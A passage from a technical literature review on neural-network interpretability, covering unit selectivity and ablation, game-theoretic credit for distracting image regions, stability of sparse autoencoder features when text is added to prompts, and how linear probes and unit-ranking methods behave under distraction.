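A unit's selectivity index is 0 if it responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020), Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues used this index for AlexNet and VGG-19, deleted units one at a time, and measured the loss on 5,000 images that the networks performed well on. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was −0.43. In the next layer it was only −0.09.

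Deleting some highly selective units improved overall performance, and AlexNet had 597 such units in that first layer. Deleting them typically made the network slightly worse on the unit's preferred category and slightly better on the rest. With 1,000 categories, an average over all images mostly reflects the rest, so a unit can look useless or harmful even though it helps with its own category. A bicycle unit might reduce the score for "dog" when an image shows both a bicycle and a dog, but Kanda and colleagues did not test this by adding objects. When they deleted many units at once, the networks performed best with a mixture of selective and less selective units.

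Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, object that ablating one unit can miss its importance because other units may carry the same information. They point to a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues in which single ablations made selectivity look unimportant, while ablating more and more units together suggested that it was beneficial. Their own experiment avoids ablation by changing how selective the units become during training:

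$$\text{loss}=\text{classification loss}-\alpha\,\overline{\mathrm{SI}}$$

Penalising selectivity with a negative $\alpha$ raised the accuracy of a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, by over 2%. On CIFAR10, another image dataset, a ResNet20 lost no accuracy when its average selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2% when selectivity fell almost to zero. Rewarding selectivity with a positive $\alpha$ reduced accuracy in every network tested. Leavitt and Morcos also found that selectivity was lower in linear combinations of units, so it had not just moved there from single units.

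These experiments show that a network can learn to classify images without highly selective units, but an ordinarily trained network may still use the selective units it has. Testing this would require ablating units in the trained network, in groups large enough to include likely substitutes.

More recently, the master's thesis *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* (Bocini, 2025) compared ten neurons in a ResNet version of CLIP. Each neuron seemed to represent a concept, such as fire or puppies, and had a selectivity of about 1.00, where 1 is the maximum. To measure the neurons' effects, Bocini set each neuron's activation to zero or doubled it and recorded how far the network's output vector moved. On average, the vector moved by about 9% of its length for the mushroom neuron and 37% for the fashion-model neuron.

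Selectivity didn't help predict these differences, but this was almost inevitable because Bocini had chosen highly selective neurons. The size of a shift doesn't show whether the neuron moves the output towards the concept. Bocini tested robustness with noise, shuffled pieces of the image and adversarial changes, but not with added objects. The thesis reports that neurons with larger effects were less robust, with a rank correlation of −0.76, but the ten pairs of scores it publishes give a correlation of about 0.02, so the claim needs checking.

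### Regions that help alone and hurt in context

Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, treat the regions of an image as players in a cooperative game, where the players share out what they achieve together. For a chosen class, the value $v(S)$ is the logit when the network sees only the regions in $S$, with a fixed colour in place of the others. Let $N$ be all the regions, $D$ the region of interest (or a group of regions), and $C$ everything else. $D$ is a contextual distractor if, for some $\gamma>0$,

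$$v(N)-v(C)\le-\gamma$$

In words, adding $D$ to the otherwise complete image lowers the logit by at least $\gamma$, but the predicted label may stay the same. A region can be a contextual distractor for "cat" while supporting "dog", and it may help "cat" when less of the image is visible.

The Shapley value averages over these smaller contexts. If there are $m$ other regions and $r_k$ is the average effect of adding $D$ when $k$ of them are visible, then

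$$\phi_D=\frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{k=0}^{m}r_k$$

The least core divides $v(N)$ among the regions differently. If $x(S)$ is the total credit that the regions in $S$ receive, one looks for the smallest $\varepsilon\ge0$ that satisfies

$$x(N)=v(N),\qquad x(S)\ge v(S)-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }S$$

Each group must then receive at least its own value minus $\varepsilon$. $\varepsilon^*$ is the smallest possible $\varepsilon$, and several divisions of the credit may achieve it.

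Suppose an image has two genuine patches, A and B, that together show a cat's face, and a distractor D:

| Visible regions | Logit for "cat" |
|---|---|
| None, A alone, or B alone | 0 |
| D alone, D and A, or D and B | 2 |
| A and B | 6 |
| A, B and D | 4 |

In the full image, patch D lowers the logit by 2, from 6 to 4. It raises the logit by 2 when at most one other patch is visible. Its Shapley value is therefore $(2+2-2)/3=2/3$.

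In the least core, D must receive at least $2-\varepsilon$, because it is worth 2 alone. A and B must together receive at least $6-\varepsilon$, and since the total is 4, this leaves at most $\varepsilon-2$ for D. The smallest $\varepsilon$ that satisfies both conditions is 2, which gives D a credit of 0. A and B can split the remaining 4 in any way that gives neither a negative credit.

| Number for D | Question it answers |
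|---|---|
| −2 | How does D change the score when everything else is visible? |
| 2/3 | How much does D add on average if the patches appear in random order? |
| 0 | How much credit does D get when the largest shortfall of any group is as small as possible? |

Only the first number shows that D lowers the score of the complete image. The least core's 0 is a compromise between D's value alone and its effect in the full image, so it doesn't mean that D has no effect.

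The gap theorem in Nagarajan and colleagues gives a minimum difference between the Shapley value and the least-core value. The regions in $C$ must receive at least $v(C)-\varepsilon^*$. That leaves at most $v(N)-v(C)+\varepsilon^*$ for $D$, which is its effect in the full image, $r_m$, plus $\varepsilon^*$. Subtracting this limit from the Shapley value gives

$$\phi_D-x(D)\ge\frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}(r_k-r_m)-\varepsilon^*$$

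The theorem assumes that the average effect of $D$ never rises as more regions become visible, so every term in the sum is at least zero. The gap is large when $D$ helps in small contexts and hurts in the full one. In the example, the bound is $(4+4)/3-2=2/3$, which equals the difference between the two values. If $\varepsilon^*$ is larger than the first part of the bound, the theorem does not guarantee a positive gap.

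The full theorem also covers other ways of weighting the context sizes, and giving more weight to large contexts lowers a distractor's credit. In the weighted Banzhaf value, for example, each of the other regions is visible with probability $p$. Distractor D gets a credit of 1 at $p=0.5$ and −0.56 at $p=0.8$, so changing $p$ can change the sign of the credit for the same network and image.

### The marker experiment and natural photographs

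Nagarajan and colleagues trained two networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), to distinguish dogs, cats and birds. To create a known distractor, they put a red marker on every dog photograph, 30% of the cat photographs and no bird photographs. The marker is mainly evidence for "dog", but it also makes "bird" unlikely, which may be why it could count as evidence for "cat" when little else was visible.

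The averages for each network come from 100 cat photographs in which the marker raised the cat logit in the weakest fifth of sampled contexts and lowered it in the strongest fifth. In the ResNet-50, the average effect was +0.35 in the weak contexts and −0.37 in the strong ones. In the vision transformer, the averages were +0.92 and −1.33. Photographs were kept only if the effect changed sign in this way, so these averages don't show how common the change is.

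They then looked for natural distractors with Salient ImageNet, a dataset in which people judged whether a visual feature belongs to the main object of an ImageNet class. They took features that most judges had placed outside the main object and again kept the regions whose effect changed from positive to negative. This left 354 contextual distractors for ResNet-50 and 108 for ViT-B/16, all in photographs that the network classified correctly. As controls, they chose 200 regions per network that affected the prediction but whose effect did not change sign in this way.

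| Region | Network | Shapley | Least core | Shapley higher in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker (mean per patch) | ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.04 | most images |
| Marker (mean per patch) | ViT-B/16 | 0.42 | −0.22 | not given |
| Natural distractor (whole region) | ResNet-50 | 2.34 | 1.26 | 82.5% |
| Natural distractor (whole region) | ViT-B/16 | 2.18 | 1.65 | 80.6% |
| Control (whole region) | ResNet-50 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 33.1% |
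| Control (whole region) | ViT-B/16 | 1.81 | 1.96 | 40.5% |

One of the natural distractors was the fire in a photograph of a stove. When most of the evidence for "stove" was already visible, adding the fire lowered the logit from 9.00 to 7.80. The Shapley value still credited the fire with 3.60, while the least core credited it with 0.85.

Changing the weighting of contexts also had the predicted effect. When Nagarajan and colleagues raised $p$ from 0.2 to 0.8 in the marker experiment, the difference between the weighted Banzhaf value and the least-core value fell from 0.46 to −0.15 for the ResNet-50 and from 1.74 to −0.09 for the vision transformer.

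These results are good evidence that averaging gives regions whose effect changes sign more credit than the least core does. Nagarajan and colleagues limit the claim to the regions they selected, and the controls differ from those regions in more than the change of sign. Their selection test requires a negative average effect in the 30% of sampled contexts with the highest logits, but the formal definition requires a negative effect in the complete image, so a region could pass the test without meeting the definition.

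The theorem also applies only to the exact least core, whereas the experiments used an approximation. The proof depends on the constraint for $C$, the complete image without the distractor. In the experiments, most constraints came from random groups that included each patch with probability 0.5. With 49 patches, such a group has a negligible chance of being exactly $C$.

In the cat example, removing the constraint on A and B lets $\varepsilon$ fall to 0 and raises the credit for D to at least 2, three times its Shapley value. In a real image, many similar groups of patches can partly substitute for the missing one. Even so, Nagarajan and colleagues cite their companion paper, in which sampling made harmful features harder to identify. This may be one reason the approximate least core still gave natural distractors substantial positive credit.

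### Applying the theory to units

The players in these games are regions of the input, so a high score for the fire doesn't show which channels respond to it. Mathematically, the players could also be channels, with $v(S)$ as the logit when only the channels in $S$ keep their activations and the rest are set to their mean activations. But "context" would then mean the other intact channels as well as the other objects in view. And one can mask a bicycle and leave the dog visible, whereas ablating a channel that responds to both removes some of the evidence for each.

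The theory would therefore need its own test on units. A researcher could take photographs of a dog with and without an added bicycle, ablate different sets of channels, and measure each remaining channel's effect on the logit for "dog". A channel would be the unit equivalent of a contextual distractor if, only with the bicycle in view, it raises the logit when few other channels are intact but lowers it when all of them are. The researcher could then ablate the channels that the Shapley value and the least core each rank highest, using new photographs with other added objects, to see which ranking better predicts the network's behaviour.

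## Do sparse autoencoder features stay the same when text is added?

Adding one sentence before a request replaces nearly half of the SAE features active at a given word in that request. This figure comes from Mei and Ma, who tested 27 SAEs on eight language models, from Pythia-70M to Llama 3.1 8B. They used 1,000 short English prompts written by another language model and altered each one in six ways.

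Two transformations put an irrelevant sentence or a competing task before the request, two wrapped the request in a format label or a response instruction, and two made small edits by adding punctuation or swapping a word. Each transformation had five constructions with three versions of each, giving 15 variants of every prompt.

### How many features stay active

For each variant, Mei and Ma compared the features with nonzero activations at the same word before and after the change.

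| Transformation | Jaccard overlap of active features | Active features that went silent | Relative size of recurring changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentence | 0.383 | 46.9% | 1.47 |
| Competing task | 0.361 | 48.7% | 1.34 |
| Response instruction | 0.394 | 45.1% | 1.20 |
| Format wrapper | 0.381 | 47.8% | 1.16 |
| Extra punctuation | 0.692 | 18.7% | 0.53 |
| Swapped word | 0.776 | 13.3% | 0.31 |

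If 50 features are active on the clean prompt, adding an irrelevant sentence deactivates about 23 of them and activates a similar number of new ones. The 27 that remain are far more than chance would give, since two random sets of 50 from a dictionary of 32,768 would share less than one feature on average. As with Balogh's recurring neurons, though, the overlap between unrelated prompts would be a fairer baseline.

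The content of the added text made little difference to these counts. A competing task silenced barely more features than an irrelevant sentence, and a format wrapper silenced about as many as either. Local edits silenced far fewer, but the comparison may be biased in their favour. These models process text from left to right, so a comma inserted after the word being measured can't affect its activations.

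These counts also depend only on whether a feature is active, so a feature whose activation falls from 10 to 0.1 counts as unchanged, while one that falls from 0.1 to zero counts as lost.

Mei and Ma also blocked attention to the added words in Pythia, which shrank the recurring changes to 5.5% of their original size for irrelevant sentences and 9.6% for competing tasks. Almost all of the effect therefore came from attention to the added words, and very little from moving the request to a later position.

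### Finding the changes that recur

The overlap figures don't show whether the same features change each time. To find features that do, Mei and Ma devised the redistribution sensitivity score (RSS), which they compute separately for each prompt and transformation. If $a_f(x_0)$ is the activation of feature $f$ on the clean prompt and $a_f(x_v)$ its activation on variant $v$, the change and its average size over all variants $V$ are

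$$\delta_{v,f}=a_f(x_v)-a_f(x_0),\qquad h_f=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}|\delta_{v,f}|$$

The absolute value keeps increases and decreases from cancelling out. The 400 features with the largest $h_f$ become candidates.

The next step checks how often each candidate changes and whether it keeps changing in the same direction. Mei and Ma average the change within each of the five constructions, then count the constructions where this average is positive, $n_f^+$, and where it is negative, $n_f^-$. They ignore only changes smaller than 0.00001. The recurrence $r_f$ and the directional consistency $c_f$ are

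$$r_f=\frac{n_f^++n_f^-}{5},\qquad c_f=\frac{\max(n_f^+,\,n_f^-)}{n_f^++n_f^-}$$

Both must be at least 0.8, so at least four of the five constructions must move the feature in the same direction. Of the candidates that pass, RSS keeps up to 20 with the largest $h_f$. MeanRSS is the average $h_f$ of these features.

Here is an invented example with one variant per construction:

| Feature | Change under each construction | $h_f$ | $r_f$ | $c_f$ | Selected |
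|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3, −2, −4, −3, +0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.8 | Yes |
| B | +6, −5, +7, −6, +5 | 5.8 | 1 | 0.6 | No |
| C | +9, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1 | No |

Feature B changes more than Feature A on average, but the direction of each change is unpredictable. Feature C responds to only one construction.

SAEs differ in the scale of their activations, so Mei and Ma divided each MeanRSS by that SAE's average over the six transformations (last column of the first table). Added text and wrappers averaged 1.29 and local edits averaged 0.42. Added text and wrappers also scored higher than local edits in all 27 SAEs and for all 1,000 prompts. Longer irrelevant text usually caused larger changes, with a median rank correlation of 0.74 over lengths from 4 to 48 tokens. But the effects of the transformations varied between models. In one layer of Pythia, MeanRSS before scaling was 8.32 for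 irrelevant sentences and only 0.32 for format wrappers.

Mei and Ma then tested the selected features on variants not used in the selection. The features moved in the expected direction 95.2% of the time, compared with 75.8% for random sets of the same size from the same candidates. The random figure may be high partly because feature activations can't go below zero, so a feature that is inactive on the clean prompt can only increase.

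In a harder test, Mei and Ma left out one whole construction. Features that had changed in all four of the other constructions moved in the expected direction in the omitted one 89.4% of the time. This fell to 84.8% when they required a change in only three of the four. The recurring changes are therefore not just reactions to particular sentences, although they are somewhat less predictable with new constructions.

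RSS can't be used to measure what share of features stays stable, because it selects features because they change. The 95.2% measures how predictable those changes are. An SAE in which 20 features changed could have the same MeanRSS as one in which 2,000 features changed by the same amount.

The selected features mostly became weaker. Decreases made up 63% of the total change after adding irrelevant sentences and 77% after adding format wrappers. Attention dilution would produce this pattern, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because decreases also made up about 60% of the change after local edits, which add little or no text.

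### Do the changes affect a classifier?

To find out whether these changes matter for a task, Mei and Ma trained linear classifiers to distinguish harmful requests from benign ones. One used SAE features from Gemma 3 4B and the other used features from Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the classifiers on clean prompts only, then froze the weights and the decision threshold. If $\tilde a_f$ is a feature's rescaled activation and $w_f$ its weight, the added text changes the classifier's score $z$ by

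$$z(x_v)-z(x_0)=\sum_f w_f\,\big(\tilde a_f(x_v)-\tilde a_f(x_0)\big)$$

Each term is one feature's exact contribution to the change, so this attribution needs no gradient approximation.

Mei and Ma measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one. On clean prompts, AUROC was 0.941 for Gemma and 0.919 for Llama. It stayed above 0.90 under every transformation, but 4.2% to 9.5% of decisions changed.

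AUROC can stay high while decisions change because it depends only on how the prompts rank. Compared with local edits, added text and wrappers raised Gemma's scores by about 0.34 for benign prompts and 0.37 for harmful ones. Because the two increases are similar, they hardly affect the ranking, but they push some benign prompts over the fixed threshold. A safety monitor using this classifier would therefore raise more false alarms even though its AUROC stayed high.

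Larger changes in features did not reliably cause more errors. In Llama, irrelevant sentences changed the selected features about twice as much as extra punctuation did, but the two altered similar shares of decisions (7.5% and 7.1%). Punctuation also reduced the average margin of the correct decision by 0.46, whereas irrelevant sentences had no clear effect on it. Across individual cases, the rank correlation between MeanRSS and the loss of margin was only 0.12 in Gemma and −0.03 in Llama. A large change in a feature has little effect if the feature's weight is small or if other changes cancel it.

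Whether changes in feature activations flip a decision also depends on the margin on the clean prompt. Suppose the correct decision has a margin of 1.5 on that prompt. With the added text, feature A, which has a weight of 2, falls by 0.5 and reduces the margin by 1.0. Feature B, which has a weight of −1, rises by 0.8 and reduces it by another 0.8. If the other features add 0.1, the margin is −0.2 and the decision is wrong. Restoring A to its clean activation raises the margin to 0.8 and corrects the error.

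Mei and Ma restored all the RSS features in this way, typically about 20 of them. This corrected 72.2% of the errors that the transformations caused in Gemma and 71.8% in Llama. Restoring features that are unstable across many prompts corrected at most 7% of the errors.

Features selected for a different transformation of the same prompt still corrected about 60% of the errors, so most of the benefit came from choosing features that are sensitive on that prompt, whatever the transformation. This fits the overlap between the lists for different transformations, since two lists of 20 share about 10 features (average Jaccard overlap of 0.354). The result also depends on the layer. In the other two Llama layers tested, restoration corrected 57% and 81% of errors.

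RSS doesn't give the best list of features for explaining these classifiers. Its features accounted for 43% of the total absolute contribution to score changes in Gemma and 56% in Llama, while 20 features that Mei and Ma chose by their measured contribution on other variants accounted for 94% and 92%. RSS finds relevant features without using the classifier's weights, but those weights help a great deal when they are available.

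The restoration experiment also changes only the classifier's inputs. The language model has already computed its activations, so it would answer or refuse the request as before. To test the model's behaviour, an experimenter would have to write the restored activations back into the residual stream and let the model generate its answer.

### A silent feature doesn't always mean a missing concept

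Some features are unreliable even when nothing distracts the model. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured each feature's sensitivity, which is how often it activates on new text that resembles the text that normally activates it. Most features had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Features like these would often fail to activate after a harmless rewording, so researchers should measure their sensitivity before attributing such a failure to a distractor.

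Mei and Ma cite work by Chanin and colleagues on another cause, feature absorption, in which a more specific feature activates in place of a general one. SAE training encourages this because it penalises total activation. Suppose the vector for "Dublin" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for capital cities and one for Dublin. Two features, each with an activation of 1, can reconstruct it at a penalty of 2. A single feature halfway between the two directions can reconstruct it just as well with an activation, and therefore a penalty, of 1.41. The general capital-city feature would then be active for "Paris" but not for "Dublin".

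An added sentence could trigger the same replacement by making a more specific feature active. The Jaccard overlap would then count the general feature as lost, even though the information is still there. One can check for this by measuring how far the reconstructed vector extends along the general feature's direction. In the Dublin example, that length is 1 whether the SAE uses one feature or two. Mei and Ma don't separate absorption from other causes, so it isn't clear how much of the turnover in their experiments comes from absorption.

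Optimised perturbations can also change which concepts an SAE appears to detect, even when the change to the input is tiny.

### Does an active feature keep the same effect?

A feature can be active in two contexts and affect the output differently in each. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. They used three SAEs trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Removing a feature always subtracts the same direction from that layer's reconstructed activation, scaled by how active the feature is. The later layers then determine how the logits change. With $\Delta^{(i)}$ as the change in context $i$ and $n$ contexts, the consistency of the effect is the average cosine similarity between pairs:

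$$C=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne k}\cos\!\big(\Delta^{(i)},\Delta^{(k)}\big)$$

It is 1 if every removal changes the logits in the same direction and near 0 if the directions are unrelated.

Hoang and colleagues first selected features that were active on at least 90% of the examples in tasks such as copying a word or applying a made-up rule. Across four tasks and three SAEs, they selected 239 features, counting a feature once for each task in which it was selected. Three had one consistent direction of effect, three had effects within a few shared directions, and the other 233 had diffuse effects or fitted no category.

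Among features linked to a city's country, 10,632 had enough data to analyze. Only 25 of these had a single consistent direction, although between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, showed some simpler structure.

The features for copying and rules affect the model's accuracy. In one task, the prompt assigns an answer to a pair of trigger words and then hides the pair among irrelevant words. Removing nine selected features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine equally active ones left it at 93.6% on average. The selected features stayed active on at least 90% of examples while the irrelevant words changed, which is good evidence that some important features stay active among distracting words. But Hoang and colleagues selected them for being active so often, so the result doesn't show how common such features are. Every query contained irrelevant words, so there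 is no version without them for comparison.

A feature can keep the same role even if its effects on the logits differ between prompts. For example, a feature that helps the model copy a word has to support "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, and the resulting logit changes may have a cosine similarity of zero. Measuring the feature's effect on the correct word's logit would show whether it still helps. A study of distractors should use that measure for copying features and compare logit directions only when the correct answer stays the same.

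A feature's effect may also depend on which other features are active. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the 16 most active features at one position in a prompt and removed random subsets of them. They then fitted a model that gives each feature a fixed effect and adds the effects up. The share of the variance in the output that the best such model fails to explain is the first-order additivity residual, $\mathrm{SAR}_1$. For two features it is

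$$\mathrm{SAR}_1=\frac{I^2}{16V},\qquad I=g(1,2)-g(1)-g(2)+g(\varnothing)$$

where $g$ is the output when only the listed features remain, and $V$ is the variance of $g$ over the four possible subsets. For two redundant features, where the output is 1 if either is present and 0 if both are missing, $I=-1$ and $V=3/16$, so a third of the variance comes from the interaction.

The features in real prompts interacted much less than this. Ma and colleagues tested six tasks on each of three models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The additive model's predictions for held-out subsets had an average rank correlation of 0.978 with the measured outputs. Adding a term for each pair of features raised the correlation to 0.996.

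In all 18 combinations of model and task, SAE features were also more additive than random mixtures of the same 16 contributions. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the median residual was 0.02 for SAE features and 0.12 for the mixtures.

The additive model worked much less well in steering experiments, which add feature directions to the activations to change a model's behaviour. With 16 published steering directions in Llama 3.1 8B, its rank correlation was only 0.587. Adding pair terms raised this to 0.779 but still left 39% of the variance unexplained. Testing each direction separately is therefore a poor way to predict the effect of combining them.

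The high additivity within prompts doesn't show that features keep their effects when text is added, because Ma and colleagues fitted a new model for each prompt and kept the text fixed while they removed features. A distractor changes the attention patterns and activates features that were not among the original 16. A feature could have a perfectly additive effect of 2 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the distracted one.

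### Are features more stable than neurons?

One might expect features to be more stable than neurons, because SAE training tries to separate concepts that share neurons. The only direct comparison among these studies points slightly the other way, but it shuffled words and added no text. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, looked for neurons and features that are active mainly in one language. For each unit $u$, they estimated how often it is active in each language $l$ and converted these rates into shares $p_{u,l}$ that sum to one. They then computed the entropy

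$$H_u=-\sum_l p_{u,l}\log p_{u,l}$$

which is low when one language accounts for most of the activity. They selected units with low entropy on ordinary text, repeated the selection after shuffling the words within each sentence, and compared the two lists.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the neuron lists had moderate to high Jaccard overlap in every language. The feature lists were about as stable for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese, where the overlap often exceeded 0.7, but less stable for several languages written in Latin script. Verma and colleagues suggest that neurons store information about language redundantly, while features reveal differences that this redundancy hides.

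The size of the pools may also affect stability. The SAEs for this model have about 131,000 features per layer, 16 times the number of neurons. An SAE this large may have several similar features for one language, and a small disturbance could replace one with another without changing much in the model. Researchers should therefore test SAEs of different sizes before concluding that features in general are less stable.

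A different change, rewriting languages such as Hindi in Latin letters, disrupted both neurons and features. Verma and colleagues found that the overlap with the original lists was typically below 0.3 for each, although the sentences kept the same words in the same order.

The neurons that stayed on the list after shuffling also mattered more to the model. Setting them to zero multiplied the model's perplexity on Hindi text by 2.8, compared with only 1.1 for the neurons that had dropped off. Verma and colleagues ran this test only on neurons.

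*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that earlier comparisons of features and neurons put neurons at a disadvantage. Those comparisons supported another argument for features, that explaining a behaviour takes far fewer features than neurons. They used the output vector of each feed-forward block, whose individual units have no special meaning, instead of the neurons inside the block. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from block outputs.

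Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits when Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients. The gap closed when they switched to RelP, an attribution method that treats attention weights and normalisation divisors as constants. About 200 neurons then reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form, with every other neuron set to its mean. RelP has a drawback for studies of distractors, because it leaves out any effect a neuron has by changing where later heads attend. But Arora and colleagues checked the circuits on the original model, where attention works normally.

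A small circuit isn't necessarily stable, since all 200 neurons could change when a sentence is added. None of these studies compares neurons and SAE features on the same questions with and without a distractor. The benchmark that Arora and colleagues used does include sentences with distractors. In "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the plural "managers" is a distractor because the next verb must agree with the singular "athlete". Their main results average over four types of sentence, so they don't show whether the distractor changes the circuit. A direct comparison would also need a separate baseline for each kind of unit, because two random lists of 100 would share on average about 1.2 neurons in a layer of Llama 3.2 1B, but only 0.08 features in the matching SAE.

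## Does a probe over many units withstand distraction better than one unit?

A probe over many units can subtract a distractor's influence, which a single unit can't do, but it learns to subtract only the kinds of influence in its training data. No published experiment seems to test single units and a probe over many units on the same distractors, although a limited search of the literature could have missed one. The comparison therefore rests on arithmetic and on experiments with related disturbances, such as noisy images, translated prompts and wrong labels.

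### What a probe can cancel

Suppose two units respond to the contents of a photograph, and the contributions of different objects add up. A dog adds 1 to the first unit and 0.5 to the second, written (1, 0.5). A bicycle adds (0.8, −0.6) and a fox adds (0.8, 0.6). The task is to tell whether a dog is present. Each threshold is halfway between the score of an empty scene, which is 0, and the score of a dog alone. Bold entries are errors.

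| In view | First unit (threshold 0.5) | Second unit (threshold 0.25) | Probe (1, 0.5) (threshold 0.625) | Probe (0.6, 0.8) (threshold 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Bicycle | **0.8** | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bicycle, 1.5 times stronger | **1.2** | −0.9 | **0.75** | 0 |
| Dog and bicycle | 1.8 | **−0.1** | 1.75 | 1 |
| Fox | **0.8** | **0.6** | **1.1** | **0.96** |

The first unit misclassifies the bicycle as a dog. The probe with weights (1, 0.5), which follow the dog's direction, classifies the ordinary bicycle correctly because the second unit's negative activation lowers the probe's score. However, a bicycle that is 1.5 times stronger pushes the score over the threshold.

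Ideally, training on photographs that include bicycles would give the probe weights of (0.6, 0.8). The bicycle's two contributions then cancel exactly, so its score is 0 at any strength. But the training photographs included no foxes, and this probe gives a fox a score of 0.96, almost the same as a dog's.

Retraining on foxes instead would not solve the problem. The weights (0.6, −0.8) give a fox a score of 0, but a dog scores only 0.2 and a bicycle scores 0.96. No useful probe over two units can cancel both distractors. A linear probe over $n$ units can cancel up to $n-1$ independent distractor directions, as long as the target is not itself a combination of them. A probe over a layer with thousands of units can therefore cancel many distractors.

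A probe's ability to subtract out a distractor is less useful when the distractor resembles the target, because subtraction then increases the noise relative to the target's signal, as in Orhan and Ma's model. If the two units have equal, independent noise, the weights that cancel a fox let through as much noise as the weights that cancel a bicycle, but they leave the dog's score five times smaller.

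Subtraction also can't help when a distractor weakens the target's contribution. If attention dilution cut the dog's contribution by more than half, both units and both probes in the table would fail to detect the dog.

### Lost information or the wrong weights

When a probe fails on distracted inputs, the units may no longer encode the information it needs, or the probe may have the wrong weights for information that is still there. Refitting the probe on distracted inputs helps distinguish these cases.

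*Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (2026) made this comparison with pixel noise. It replaced part of AlexNet with a network modelled on dendrites, the branching inputs of nerve cells, and trained linear probes to identify 1,000 image classes from the replacement's output. In one version, accuracy was 34.9% on clean images. On noisy images, a probe fitted on clean images scored 17.0% and a refitted probe scored 24.7%, so refitting recovered 43% of the lost accuracy.

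Adding an object might give different results from adding pixel noise, which is random, because an object may shift the activations in a consistent direction. In the two-unit example, retraining on bicycles removes their influence completely.

Refitting a probe shows what information is available under distraction, but a monitor in use has fixed weights. Mei and Ma's safety classifiers were also frozen, and their ranking of prompts degraded less than their decisions did. Factuality probes face the same difficulty if a conversation adds material unlike anything in their training data.

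### Ranking units by their weights

Ranking units by their probe weights can give a different order from scoring each unit separately. In the two-unit example, the difference in means between photographs with and without a dog is 1 for the first unit and 0.5 for the second, so the first ranks higher. The probe weights are 0.6 and 0.8, which rank the second unit higher because it contributes more to cancelling the effect of bicycles.

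Changing only the probe's training data can reverse the ranking of the units. The first unit ranks higher with weights (1, 0.5) and the second with weights (0.6, 0.8), although the network is the same. A study that trains a new probe on distracted inputs could therefore report a changed attribution when only the probe's task has changed.

Antverg and Belinkov compared three ways of ranking the units in multilingual BERT: by difference in means, by the weights of a linear probe, and by a Gaussian method. The Gaussian method assumes that activations follow a normal distribution. It adds one unit at a time, choosing whichever most improves prediction when combined with those already chosen.

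The experiments covered 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense and gender, in nine languages. Using three layers for each available pair of language and attribute gave 156 configurations.

Researchers usually judge a ranking of units by training a probe on the top $k$ and measuring its accuracy. They often use the same kind of probe that produced the ranking, so a strong classifier can make a poor ranking look good. Antverg and Belinkov separated the classifier's effect from the ranking's quality by pairing both a linear and a Gaussian classifier with each ranking, its reverse, and a random order.

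In almost half of the configurations, the top-ranked units gave higher accuracy than random units, which in turn gave higher accuracy than the bottom-ranked units. In the rest, one classifier using random or even bottom-ranked units could beat the other classifier using its own top-ranked units.

Some of these wins came from the Gaussian classifier's tendency to memorise which words go with which labels. In other configurations, the Gaussian classifier failed because too few informative units had normally distributed activations. Yet with only a few units, even the linear classifier did better using the Gaussian ranking than its own. With more units, the linear ranking was better.

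In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to recognise parts of speech from selected units in BERT. Thirty random units gave an average accuracy of 0.81, and 100 random units gave 0.92. The top 100 units by difference in means gave 0.96, only 0.04 more than the 100 random units. High accuracy under distraction would therefore be weak evidence that a probe had found the right units.

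One proposal is to judge a method by its agreement with other methods. Among six methods, the difference in means agreed most with the rest, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.27, compared with 0.02 for random lists. The Gaussian method agreed least, at 0.09.

Agreement between methods is also biased, because three of the six are linear probes that differ only in their training penalty, so they are likely to agree whether or not they are right. The difference in means isn't a probe, so its agreement with the probes is more informative, but it still doesn't show that the model uses the units.

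### Encoded information and used information

Antverg and Belinkov tested which units the model uses by changing them and recording the words it predicted. In most configurations, they could set about 400 units to zero in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the output. The input included every word the model had to predict, so this result may understate how much the model relies on these units when it has to guess a hidden word.

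They had more success moving units towards their mean activation for another label. To change a verb from present to past tense, for example, they set

$$a_u\leftarrow a_u+\alpha_u\big(\overline a_u(\text{past})-\overline a_u(\text{present})\big)$$

where $\alpha_u$ falls from 8 for the highest-ranked unit to 0 for the lowest. The change succeeds if "makes" becomes "made". It fails if "makes" becomes "prepared", because the verb itself has changed.

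For Spanish gender in layer 2, moving the top 50 units by difference in means changed 49% of the predicted words, and 37% of all predictions changed only in gender. Zeroing the same 50 units changed 1% of the words, none of them only in gender.

They report detailed results for English tense, Spanish number and Spanish gender at three layers each. The figures below are averages over these nine cases, taken at the point where moving more units no longer helped much.

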